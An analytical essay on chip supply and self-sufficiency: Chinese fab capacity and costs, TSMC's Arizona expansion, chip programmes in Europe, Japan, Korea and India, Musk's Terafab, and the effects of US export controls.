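The 66% figure in Li's *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (2026) comes from the Goldman Sachs forecast. Caixin Global's *China's Advanced Chip Supply to Surge 46% Annually Through 2035, Goldman Says* (2026) describes the same forecast as a fall in the shortfall from 92% to 34%. Goldman expects China to produce 410,000 advanced wafers a month in 2035 and to need 619,000. Supply would have to grow by 46% a year for ten years, and demand by only 17% a year.

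Those growth rates imply a supply of about 9,000 wafers a month in 2025, whereas SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 45,000. Yield could explain the difference. If 23% of the chips on 45,000 wafers worked, they would equal the output of about 10,000 perfect wafers. Goldman may therefore be adjusting its wafer count for failed chips, in which case its forecast depends as much on better yields as on new fabs.

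A rate based on wafers also counts a 7nm wafer the same as a 2nm one. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's. If each of the 209,000 imported wafers carried twice as many transistors as a Chinese one, China would be making about 50% of its advanced transistors in 2035, not 66%. The forecast also doesn't require the foundries to use Chinese machines. Goldman notes that they still rely on ASML for advanced DUV lithography.

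A forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a weak source, reports a Bernstein forecast that Chinese companies will be able to supply 104% of China's demand for AI chips in 2028 ($91 billion of supply against $88 billion of demand). The forecast counts chips by the nationality of the company that sells them. Goldman expects CXMT to meet only about 40% of China's HBM demand that year, so many of these accelerators would contain imported memory unless other Chinese memory makers fill the gap.

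### The efficiency penalty

Chinese fabrication costs much more per working chip than the price of a wafer suggests. The Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for comparable wafers and that its 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's, according to Asia Times. A buyer who pays for whole wafers would then pay

$\frac{1.4 \text{ to } 1.5}{1/3} = 4.2 \text{ to } 4.5$

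times as much for each chip that works. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) gives nearly the same figures for 5nm. They may go back to the same sources, so they don't count for much as confirmation, and SMIC's yield may have improved since.

The penalty is somewhat smaller for complete accelerators, because profit makes up so much of the price of Nvidia's chips. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar. The two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar, so the Ascend may be competitive for generating answers, where memory is often the limit. In practice, Nvidia's better software widens the gap. In September 2026, the Russian technology news site CNews reported that makers of Chinese chips had raised prices by as much as 50% in two months as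 foreign memory became more expensive.

Power use is harder to compare because it depends on a chip's design as well as its manufacturing process. In Ahmad and Wagner's figures, the fastest core of the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts. A core in Apple's M1, from 2020, uses about the same power but is 57% faster at integer calculations.

The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that Chinese chips needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to produce the same amount of text. After technology companies complained about their bills, some provinces offered data centres using Chinese chips discounts of up to half on electricity. If a chip uses 40% more electricity, a 29% discount offsets the difference, so a discount of half would make it cheaper to run than the H20. The chip still uses the extra electricity, but the province pays for it instead of the data centre.

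The push to use domestic chips has also caused delays. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. It went back to Nvidia chips and delayed the model. This is one case, from a time when Huawei's software was less mature, so it can't show how much Chinese AI development has slowed overall.

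### Supply that a foreign licence can't stop

In return, China gets accelerators that no foreign government can withhold by refusing a licence for finished chips or memory. In Huawei's 2026 output, these are the 990,000 chips that probably contain Chinese memory. Together they provide about 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), only about 2% of Nvidia's output but 30 times the 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained Llama 3. Most of them are 950PRs, which are better suited to processing prompts than to training. The 240,000 with Chinese HBM provide about 120,000 H100e, seven times the number of H100s Meta used.

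At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the 990,000 chips would cost about $20 billion a year, and B300s with the same combined rated speed would cost $6 billion, so China pays a premium of up to roughly $14 billion a year for this supply. The true figure is probably lower, since the 950PR has cheaper memory than the 950DT. If the chance of losing all foreign accelerators were 20% a year, the supply would need to prevent $70 billion of damage in such a loss to justify the $14 billion premium.

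That comparison assumes China could buy as many B300s as it liked, which it can't. For chips the United States already refuses to sell, the alternative to an inefficient Chinese accelerator is often a smuggled chip or none. China accepts the premium by choice only when it turns down chips it could have, such as the H200, which has about twice the rated speed of an Ascend 950.

China is better protected in ordinary chips. CSIS reports that it now has about half of the world's capacity for older process nodes, where its own chipmaking machines are also most useful. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has directed SMIC to license its two most advanced processes to Hua Hong, which could give China a second domestic source of 7nm chips and reduce its reliance on SMIC.

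Every advanced chip that China makes still depends on ASML machines already in its fabs. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would ban companies from servicing these machines at SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other Chinese chipmakers, and would press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. A servicing ban would reduce output less if Chinese lithography machines were ready before the ASML ones wore out.

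## Chip plants built for independence outside China

The United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and India can all buy ASML's machines and have its engineers service them, so their governments don't need to replace every foreign supplier. Most want a larger domestic share of one production stage, usually fabrication, and none is attempting autarky. A fair test of these programmes is whether the domestic share is growing as planned and whether the plants could keep working in the emergency that justified them.

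### The American target

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories and a 25% tax credit for investment in them, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. The Biden administration aimed for the United States to make about a fifth of the world's leading-edge processors by 2030. The Trump administration has also taken stakes in companies and imposed tariffs.

In August 2025 the US government bought about a tenth of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already promised the company as grants. Taxpayers will gain if Intel recovers. But the deal added no money for fabs, and it removed conditions that had tied payments to construction milestones. Owning part of Intel may also make it harder for the government to withdraw support if the company doesn't catch up.

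Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* reports that the government is considering a broad tariff on chips, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States. "They're going to be built in America," Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of chips, according to International Business Times' *Lutnick Confirms Trump Admin Is Working On Tariffs On Key Industry* (2026). Such a tariff would work mainly as a threat, because a company could avoid it by making that commitment long before its fab produced any chips.

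At a ceremony for TSMC's newest Arizona plant on 4 December 2026, Lutnick said that when Trump took office the United States made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips it used, and that the share was heading for 40% and then 50% (The Independent, *Trump Puts Lutnick onstage as China Chip Controversy Shadows TSMC Groundbreaking*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Lutnick Says U.S. Chip Output Will Cover Half of Domestic Demand* (2026) omits "cutting-edge", which makes the claim much larger. The United States had 12% of the world's capacity for all chips when SIA and BCG made their cost estimate, so a starting share below 2% makes sense only for the newest ones.

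Whether 50% is plausible depends on what counts as American use. TSMC told investors in 2025 that about 30% of its capacity at 2nm and beyond would eventually be in Arizona. If that amounts to 30% of the world's cutting-edge output, and people and companies in the United States use 60% of the world's output, Arizona's production would equal half of American use. But if "use" means everything that American companies order, including chips for phones they sell abroad, the share would be about 40%, judging by the three-quarters of TSMC's revenue that comes from North American customers. TSMC's later expansion plans could raise both figures, and Intel and Samsung also have advanced fabs in the United States.

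The timing is much less certain. The table shows how far behind Taiwan the Arizona plants are.

| Arizona fab | Process | Progress in Arizona | Volume production in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4nm | volume production since late 2024 | 2022 |
| Second | 3nm | volume production due in the second half of 2027 | end of 2022 |
| Third | 2nm | equipment due from September 2027 | end of 2025 |
| Fourth | 2nm or newer | site preparation under way in July 2026 | end of 2025 |
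| Fifth | 1.4nm, according to Trump | groundbreaking in December 2026 | planned for 2028 |

TSMC started making 4nm chips in Arizona between two and three years after it did in Taiwan, but the gap will be almost five years for 3nm chips. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC earned a third of its wafer revenue from 3nm and 2nm chips (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), neither of which it could make in Arizona at the time.

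Equipment for the second fab may be arriving later than expected. Taiwan News reported in November 2025 that installation would be complete by the second quarter of 2026, but Chen (2026) writes in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the machines would only begin to arrive in the fourth quarter. The production date has not slipped, though. Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that production would start in the second half of 2027, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter.

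TSMC and the White House disagree about the size of the company's investment. At the December ceremony, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, mentioned $100 billion of additional investment, and Trump added it to the existing $265 billion to get $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that the $265 billion already included the $100 billion, which Wei had first announced in July (*TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*, 2026). The White House stood by its figure. Wei said in July that when the plants open would depend on the market.

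The Independent credits the CHIPS Act with funding the new plant. TSMC's direct grant under the act is at most $6.6 billion, or 2.5% of its planned investment. The act's tax credit could be worth far more, but under the original law it covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026. That deadline may help explain the December groundbreaking for a plant with no announced opening date.

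Taiwan's capacity is growing too. TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants there over the next several years, while the complete Arizona site will have 12. TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026) reports the response of Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, to Trump's earlier prediction that the United States would reach 50%. Kung counted 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan and said the Americans can't match that number however much they build. The number of plants is a poor measure of their output, but the world will probably depend on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips well into the 2030s.

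### What Arizona costs and what it still imports

TSMC estimates that its overseas fabs, including those in Arizona and Japan, will reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points for the next few years and by 3 to 4 points later. At its mid-2026 revenue, 2 to 3 points would be $3.2 billion to $4.8 billion a year. TSMC doesn't publish the cost of a wafer from Arizona.

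This gives a rough idea of the extra cost per wafer. If overseas fabs bring in a share $s$ of revenue, sell at Taiwanese prices and have costs $k$ times as high, they reduce the gross margin by

$d = s \, c \, (k-1)$

where $c$ is the share of revenue that production costs would take up if every wafer came from Taiwan. TSMC's gross margin of 67.7% implies that $c$ is about 0.30. If overseas fabs bring in 10% of revenue and reduce the margin by 2.5 points, their costs are 84% higher than in Taiwan. If they later bring in 30% and reduce it by 3.5 points, their costs are 39% higher. (TSMC hasn't disclosed these shares.) The total penalty can therefore grow even as each overseas wafer gets cheaper to make. The early figure also includes the cost of starting up new plants, which should fade.

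The penalty appears manageable. TSMC (2025) cut its estimate of that year's margin loss from 2–3 points to 1–2, mainly because the whole company had grown. Rick Cassidy, then head of its American division, said in October 2024 that trial production in Arizona had a yield about 4 percentage points higher than that of comparable plants in Taiwan. If so, the higher costs come from construction, labour and small scale rather than a lack of skill.

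The Arizona subsidiary's profits have been erratic. They fell from NT$4.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to NT$41 million ($1.3 million) in the third, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025). But the subsidiary also pays to prepare its next fabs, so its profits are a poor measure of how efficiently the first one runs. By July 2026 the first fab was contributing to profits again, according to Chen.

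Buyers pay only part of the difference. Lisa Su, chief executive of the chip designer AMD, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan. This hardly matters for AI accelerators, since a 20% rise in the cost of producing an Nvidia B200 would equal only 4% to 5% of its price.

The low premium buys limited protection, because much of an accelerator still comes from abroad. Nvidia announced its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, but the wafer had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC was still applying for permits to build a packaging plant in Arizona, according to a transcript on the forum SemiWiki, apparently from January 2026. Amkor is building one nearby and plans to open it in 2028. If Taiwan were blockaded before either plant opened, few other plants could turn Arizona's processors into finished accelerators.

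High-bandwidth memory (HBM) still comes mainly from South Korea, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines from the Netherlands and photoresist from Japan. All three countries are American allies, and a crisis over Taiwan wouldn't necessarily stop their exports. TSMC's researchers in Taiwan, who develop each new process, would be harder to replace. TSMC says that developing a process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years, and that "there are no shortcuts". If Taiwan were cut off, TSMC's Arizona plants could keep making chips with their existing processes, but the next generation might be delayed by years.

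### Europe's 20%

The European Union set a target of making 20% of the world's chips, by value, in 2030. Its 2023 Chips Act was supposed to attract much of the necessary investment. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, concluded that the act was very unlikely to be enough to meet the target. The European Commission itself forecast that Europe's share would rise from 9.8% in 2022 to only 11.7% in 2030.

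The auditors pointed out that Europe would have to roughly quadruple its capacity to reach the target, because it needs to double its share of a market that is expected to double. The Commission controlled only about €4.5 billion of an estimated €86 billion in funding and had no power to coordinate the rest, which was to come from national governments and companies. The world's leading chipmakers had budgeted €405 billion for 2020 to 2023 alone. The auditors also warned that Europe was relying on a few large projects, so losing one could have a serious effect. Three months later, Intel cancelled the largest, a plant in Magdeburg planned at about €30 billion.

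A target based on value is also a poor guide to how secure Europe's supply is. If a region made no memory and had 10% of world chip revenue in 2025, its share would fall to about 6% in 2026 even if its sales grew as fast as Gartner expects for all non-memory chips. The share would fall because memory prices have risen so much, even though the region had lost no production. Europe makes very little memory, so its actual share is probably falling in a similar way.

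European carmakers would gain more from a reliable supply of ordinary chips, and some of the investment serves that purpose. TSMC is building a fab in Dresden, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP as partners, to make older types of chip for cars and industry. But the Nexperia dispute showed that wafers from Hamburg are of little use to a carmaker if the packaging plant is in China, and the 20% target gives governments no particular reason to reduce that dependence.

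### Japan, South Korea and India

Japan has the boldest technical target. Eight companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2nm chips in Hokkaido. At the time, Japan's most advanced processor fabs were at about 40nm. Rapidus had working 2nm transistors on its pilot line by July 2025 and aims to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028. *Japan's 2nm Foundry, Korea's $950B AI Bet Drive Chip Race* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, reports ¥631.5 billion (about $4 billion) in new government subsidies this year. Total public support through March 2028 should reach about ¥2.9 trillion ($18 billion).

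Rapidus gets its technology from IBM, which trained more than 150 Rapidus engineers at its research centre in Albany, New York. Taiwan also began with an American licence, from RCA, but RCA's process was old and had already worked in a factory. IBM gave up its own chip factories in 2015 and has never mass-produced 2nm chips, so Rapidus has to work out for itself how to get a good yield. If Rapidus meets its target, it will reach mass production about five years after its founding, which TSMC considers the shortest normal time for a company with decades of practice.

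Rapidus also needs customers whose orders will give it manufacturing practice. It has agreements with Tenstorrent, a North American designer of AI chips, and Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, but neither is likely to order as many wafers as Apple or Nvidia. According to Hart, Rapidus plans to charge about $18,500 to $21,500 a wafer, while press reports put TSMC's price for a 2nm wafer at around $30,000. At roughly a third off TSMC's price, Rapidus would be cheaper per working chip only if its yield were less than a third lower.

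TSMC is adding a 3nm fab in Japan. This is a safer way than Rapidus to get advanced production on Japanese soil, and it would help if an earthquake or a blockade stopped production in Taiwan. Rapidus adds protection mainly against the risk that a foreign owner puts other customers first. Japan's government is paying a great deal for that protection, although a successful second foundry would also be useful to chip designers everywhere.

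South Korea's plan of June 2026 is the largest of these programmes, and its aim is almost the opposite of self-sufficiency. Teo (2026), in *South Korea's chip cluster strategy to stay ahead in AI race*, describes it as a bet on making the country indispensable to the AI supply chain. South Korea leads in HBM but lags in AI processors and foundry work. Being indispensable gives a country some protection against an embargo, but none against a shortage of Dutch chipmaking machines. Deutscher (2026), in *South Korea launches $584B chip manufacturing initiative with Samsung, SK hynix*, reports that the two companies will supply most of the 900 trillion won and build two fabs each. The new fabs will be in the southwest, far from the industry around Seoul, and critics doubt that the region has enough engineers and infrastructure. They won't open soon, since SK hynix's current flagship site took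 nine years to build.

India is starting from almost nothing in fabrication, although about a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, mostly for foreign companies. Its first commercial fab, a joint project of the Indian conglomerate Tata and Taiwan's PSMC, is supposed to process 50,000 wafers a month at 28nm. That is a sensible target for a newcomer, since car and appliance makers will need such chips for years. In *Why no country can be 'aatmanirbhar' in semiconductor sector* (the Hindi word means self-reliant), Kotasthane expected in 2025 that production would take at least four years. He thinks India should aim for a strong position in several stages of chip production to gain some leverage over other countries. Packaging suits India best because it needs more labour than other stages. But packaging plants import their wafers and materials, so India's protective tariffs would make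 them less competitive.

### Why AI companies design chips but don't make them

AI companies have their own reasons to want independence. Accelerators are scarce, and most of the price of an Nvidia chip is profit. Companies also face what economists call hold-up. Once a company has written its software for one supplier's chips, it can't easily switch, so the supplier can raise prices or serve a rival first. A company that foresees this may prefer to make its own chips, even if a specialist could make them more cheaply.

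Companies can deal with most of this by designing their own accelerators. Suppose a company would pay Nvidia $30,000 for a chip, and an equally good chip of its own design would cost $12,000, including the fees of a design partner such as Broadcom. It would save $18,000 per chip, so a design that cost $1 billion would pay for itself after about 56,000 chips. Only a few companies need that many, but Google and Amazon need far more. Both use their own chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, and rent them to other AI developers. Even a slightly worse chip strengthens its owner's position in negotiations with Nvidia.

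Making its own chips would save a company much less than designing them. If $1,000 of the $12,000 goes to the foundry for the processor itself, a company that matched TSMC's costs would save about $600 a chip, because TSMC's operating profit is 60% of its revenue. That is a thirtieth of what the company saved by designing its own chip. It would save nothing if its costs were 2.5 times TSMC's. At the 22% learning rate, a manufacturer with a thirteenth of TSMC's experience would have costs about that high, and most newcomers would have far less experience.

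Google and Amazon depend less on Nvidia than they used to, but just as much on TSMC and the makers of HBM. A new chip design doesn't add capacity if TSMC's lines are full. A large customer can protect itself better with a contract. According to Hart, Nvidia and other companies have signed five-year agreements to buy memory from South Korea's SK Group. Tesla has a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung, which gives it a second source of chips without having to run a fab itself. Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, reportedly began trial production of 2nm chips in September 2026 and should reach full volume in the second half of 2027.

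### Terafab

In August 2026 Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and Tesla announced plans for their own chip complex, Terafab, in Grimes County, Texas, with a first investment of $16.8 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports that Terafab is to make processors for Tesla's robots and driverless taxis, and for data centres that SpaceX wants to put in space. The site would handle processors, memory, packaging and testing, and would eventually have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space.

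The first investment can pay for only a small part of this. It is less than the $20 billion cost of a single advanced fab, and equals $168 per square foot of the finished site. *Elon Musk's Vision* (Kachru, 2026) reports that SpaceX expects later phases to raise the total significantly. Texas is contributing $30 million, less than 0.2% of the first investment, so Terafab depends far more on private money than Rapidus does.

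SpaceX and Tesla justify the project by forecasting that they will need more than a terawatt of computing power a year, measured by the electricity the chips draw. A leading accelerator draws about a kilowatt, so a terawatt would power about a billion of them, or 170 times the number that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. A terawatt is also about twice the average electricity use of the United States, which helps explain the interest in solar-powered data centres in space.

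Making a billion accelerators the size of a B200 each year would take roughly 33 million wafers, even with a perfect yield, since about 30 fit on a wafer. If each fab processed 400,000 wafers a year, as in McKinsey's cost model, that would require more than 80 fabs. At $20 billion each, they would cost about $1.7 trillion, a hundred times the first investment. The companies haven't said when they expect to need a terawatt a year, and the figure is no basis for judging the first phase. But if they ever needed just 1% of it, that would still be 10 million accelerators a year, roughly one fab's annual output.

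The first phase is expected to use 14A, a process that Intel is still developing. This is Terafab's best answer to TSMC's warning about shortcuts, because Musk's companies won't have to invent a process themselves. It also suits Intel, which said in 2025 that it might abandon 14A if it couldn't find a major outside customer. But Musk's companies will depend on Intel instead of TSMC, and Intel has little experience making chips for other companies. If 14A is late or has a poor yield, Terafab will have the same problem.

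Chip plants in the United States usually start production more than two years after construction begins, which would put Terafab's first production in late 2028 at the earliest. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about four and a half years from announcement to volume production, and at that pace Terafab would reach volume production in early 2031. TSMC had already made the same chips in Taiwan, whereas Terafab will have a new workforce and a new process.

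Memory may be even harder to make. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985, and its 14A process is for processors, so Terafab would need another company's memory technology. It also couldn't simply use the same machines for both products. Deutscher explains that memory cells store charge in tiny capacitors that work poorly below about 10nm, so chipmakers use older processes for them. SpaceX and Tesla think that having everything in one place will shorten the production cycle. It would save some days of shipping, but an advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab. The larger benefit may be that engineers can test and correct new designs sooner.

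Terafab would also buy its machines and materials from the usual suppliers. Intel designed 14A around ASML's newest EUV machines. Musk's companies would gain control over who gets the output. They wouldn't have to wait behind Apple and Nvidia in a shortage, which could justify a high cost per chip if a missing processor would otherwise leave a finished robot or car unsold. But they would be more vulnerable to a failure at the site than they are now, since a single power cut or fire in Texas could stop production of their processors and memory, as well as packaging, all at once.

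Producing only for its owners also leaves Terafab exposed to a fall in their demand. If 60% of a wafer's cost is fixed, running a fab at half its capacity raises the cost of each wafer by 60%. A foundry with many customers can offer its spare capacity to others, as the foundries did when carmakers cancelled their orders in 2020. Terafab could do this only if it learned to serve outside customers, which it might have to do if robots sold badly.

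### Ford's rubber plantation

Henry Ford also tried to free his company from foreign suppliers. In the 1920s most of the world's rubber came from British and Dutch colonies in Asia, and in 1922 Britain began restricting exports from its colonies there to raise the price. In 1927 Ford acquired about 10,000 square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon to grow rubber for his cars, and the settlement there became known as Fordlandia.

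Rubber trees grow far apart in their native Amazon. Ford's managers, who knew little about tropical farming, planted them close together, as growers did in Asia. But South American leaf blight, a fungus absent from Asia, spread easily between neighbouring trees and ruined the plantation. Workers rioted in 1930 over the food and the strict rules. The company started again at a second site, Belterra, which produced about 750 tonnes in 1942 against a goal of 38,000. In 1945 Ford sold both sites to the Brazilian government for about $250,000, after spending around $20 million.

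The original supply problem had disappeared long before, as Britain ended its restrictions in 1928 and the price of rubber collapsed soon afterwards. A rubber tree takes six or seven years to start producing latex, so even healthy trees would have come too late for the shortage that justified planting them. Terafab could have the same problem with memory, which is extremely expensive in 2026 but may not be by the time a new plant opens. Terafab would avoid this only if demand for AI chips stayed far ahead of supply for several more years, while TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix all build new fabs.

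The comparison is unfair to Terafab in one respect, because Musk's companies have brought in a chipmaker, whereas Ford's managers ignored people who knew how to grow rubber. Ford also succeeded in making his own steel and glass at his River Rouge plant near Detroit, using methods that other companies had already mastered. Relying on an unfinished process such as 14A is riskier than making steel at River Rouge was, but less risky than Ford's attempt to grow rubber in the Amazon.

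Until Japan's conquests of 1942, Ford could still buy rubber from Asia, so the failure of its plantation cost the company money but didn't stop it from making cars. Tesla's contract with Samsung could similarly keep it supplied with chips if Terafab is late.

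## Whether export controls speed up self-sufficiency

The United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese AI companies can't rely on foreign suppliers for them. Critics say these export controls have mainly pushed China towards self-sufficiency sooner. Defenders reply that China had chosen self-sufficiency years earlier, and that the controls make it harder to achieve.

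### Four years of controls

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States requires licences to sell China Nvidia's A100 and H100, and machines for making advanced processors and memory |
| July and September 2023 | Japan and then the Netherlands start licensing exports of some chipmaking machines, including ASML's better immersion DUV models |
| October 2023 | The American limits expand to cover the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China |
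| December 2024 | The United States adds high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more types of machine |
| April 2025 | It halts sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, and allows them again three months later |
| January 2026 | It starts to consider licences for the faster H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

The United States had already begun limiting sales to Huawei in 2019 and to SMIC in 2020, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

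The 2022 export limits depended on both a chip's speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange, kept the chips just as fast at AI calculations, and sold them as the A800 and H800. When new limits covered those chips too, it designed the much slower H20. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes how the Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and then reversed the decision.

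By the time the United States reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government had become the larger obstacle to them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that American regulators wanted Chinese buyers to use H200s only inside China, while Beijing told those buyers to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026 under Chinese import licences, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

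Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November it announced it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were then waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

The newest American rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, because the US government thinks buyers there may pass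 them on. The rule also formally ends a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

The rule also gives foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That makes it harder for Chinese companies to have TSMC make the accelerators they design, so more of that work may go to SMIC.

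Congress is considering tighter limits on chipmaking machines. Besides the ban on servicing, the MATCH Act would restrict sales of immersion DUV machines and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026).

### How controls could hasten substitution

Export controls give Chinese suppliers customers they had struggled to win. CSIS argues that after decades of official pressure, Chinese companies became willing to switch to domestic suppliers once they risked losing access to foreign chips altogether. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These sales fund Huawei's next designs and give SMIC more experience manufacturing chips. They are protected much as French cotton spinners were by Napoleon's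 blockade, except that a foreign government imposed the controls.

Controls also give Chinese companies a reason to solve engineering problems together. An AI developer that can buy Nvidia's chips will write its software for them and leave Huawei to fix its own chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after failing to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. But before it released V4 in April 2026, it worked with Huawei's engineers and gave Huawei early access to the model so that Huawei's chips would run it well. It did not give Nvidia or AMD the same access. CSIS sees similar coordination between Chinese fabs and toolmakers. The secret project to build an EUV machine in Shenzhen reportedly relies on former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines.

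The threat of a cut-off also makes chips a higher political priority. Officials can more easily ask companies to accept slower domestic chips, and taxpayers to fund them, after foreign supply has stopped once. This fits the theory that frequent coercion leads its targets to build alternatives.

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has said that American policy has "already largely backfired". Nvidia argues in a written statement prepared for Congress that the restrictions can give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, according to Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial in Chinese state media. ASML likewise says that the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a user-submitted item on a Chinese news portal.

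Both companies have a lot of money at stake. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. The other side has commercial interests too. Dario Amodei opposes selling China either powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers.

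### Why controls on machines pull the other way

The Big Fund and the 70% self-sufficiency target are years older than the controls, so China's government would probably have kept supporting chipmakers without them. It might also have protected Huawei from Nvidia, since it blocked most H200 sales when the United States allowed them. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own industry than keep relying on better Nvidia chips. If so, Nvidia wouldn't regain the Chinese market if the controls were lifted.

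A critic of the controls could answer that Beijing limits imports, and Chinese companies accept the limits, only because the United States had cut them off before. The H200 episode can't settle this because it came after more than three years of controls.

The stronger part of the reply is that controls on accelerators raise demand for Chinese chips, but controls on chipmaking machines and HBM limit how many Chinese factories can make. Output in any year can't exceed the smaller of demand and capacity. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million home-made accelerators and there is enough memory for 1.5 million. A new ban on Nvidia's chips that raised demand to 3 million would make those 1.5 million more expensive but wouldn't increase output that year.

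Huawei seems to be in roughly this position. Tom's Hardware reports that prices of its Ascend 950PR had risen by about 20%, and that its planned output of 750,000 chips was likely to fall short of demand. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of wafer processing to final packaging, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC. High prices help pay for more capacity, but that capacity comes later, and only if Chinese fabs can get the machines.

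CSIS concedes that the machine controls have, for now, kept China from making chips much beyond 7nm. It also thinks Chinese toolmakers' recent gains probably come from equipment for older processes. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28nm production. Tim Rühlig, an analyst quoted in DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026), says China faces a "brick wall" and may need about a decade to catch up.

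Export controls probably speed up the switch to Chinese products most where those products were already nearly good enough, and least in lithography and HBM. The controls may also slow China's progress less over time, because fabs that can't buy foreign machines become customers for Chinese toolmakers.

### Separating the controls from the trend

CSIS's best evidence that the controls sped up self-sufficiency is that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 10–15% before the controls to 35% in 2025. But during those years the Big Fund's second phase was investing in toolmakers, and China was building fabs quickly. CSIS also has no comparison group of products that the controls didn't affect.

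Export controls mostly leave older types of chip alone, yet substitution has gone furthest in those chips, which suggests that something other than the controls is driving it. China's capacity for these chips grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025, and most of that period came before the 2022 rules. CSIS replies that buyers are switching in case new controls cover these chips too. That may be right, but it would mean that the controls affect every kind of chip, so there would be no unaffected group to compare with when measuring their effect.

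Huawei's growth is similarly hard to interpret. Its expected revenue in 2026 is 60% higher than in 2025, but TrendForce projected that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60%. Huawei could reach its forecast without gaining market share.

Defenders of the controls can also misread dates, for example by crediting the controls with the 9.8% fall in China's chip output in 2022. The October rules were in force for less than three months of that year, and demand for phones and PCs was falling worldwide.

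Better-designed studies compare companies or industries that a restriction affected with others that it didn't. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls with other American suppliers. The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including customers the controls didn't target. Together they lost about $130 billion in stock-market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

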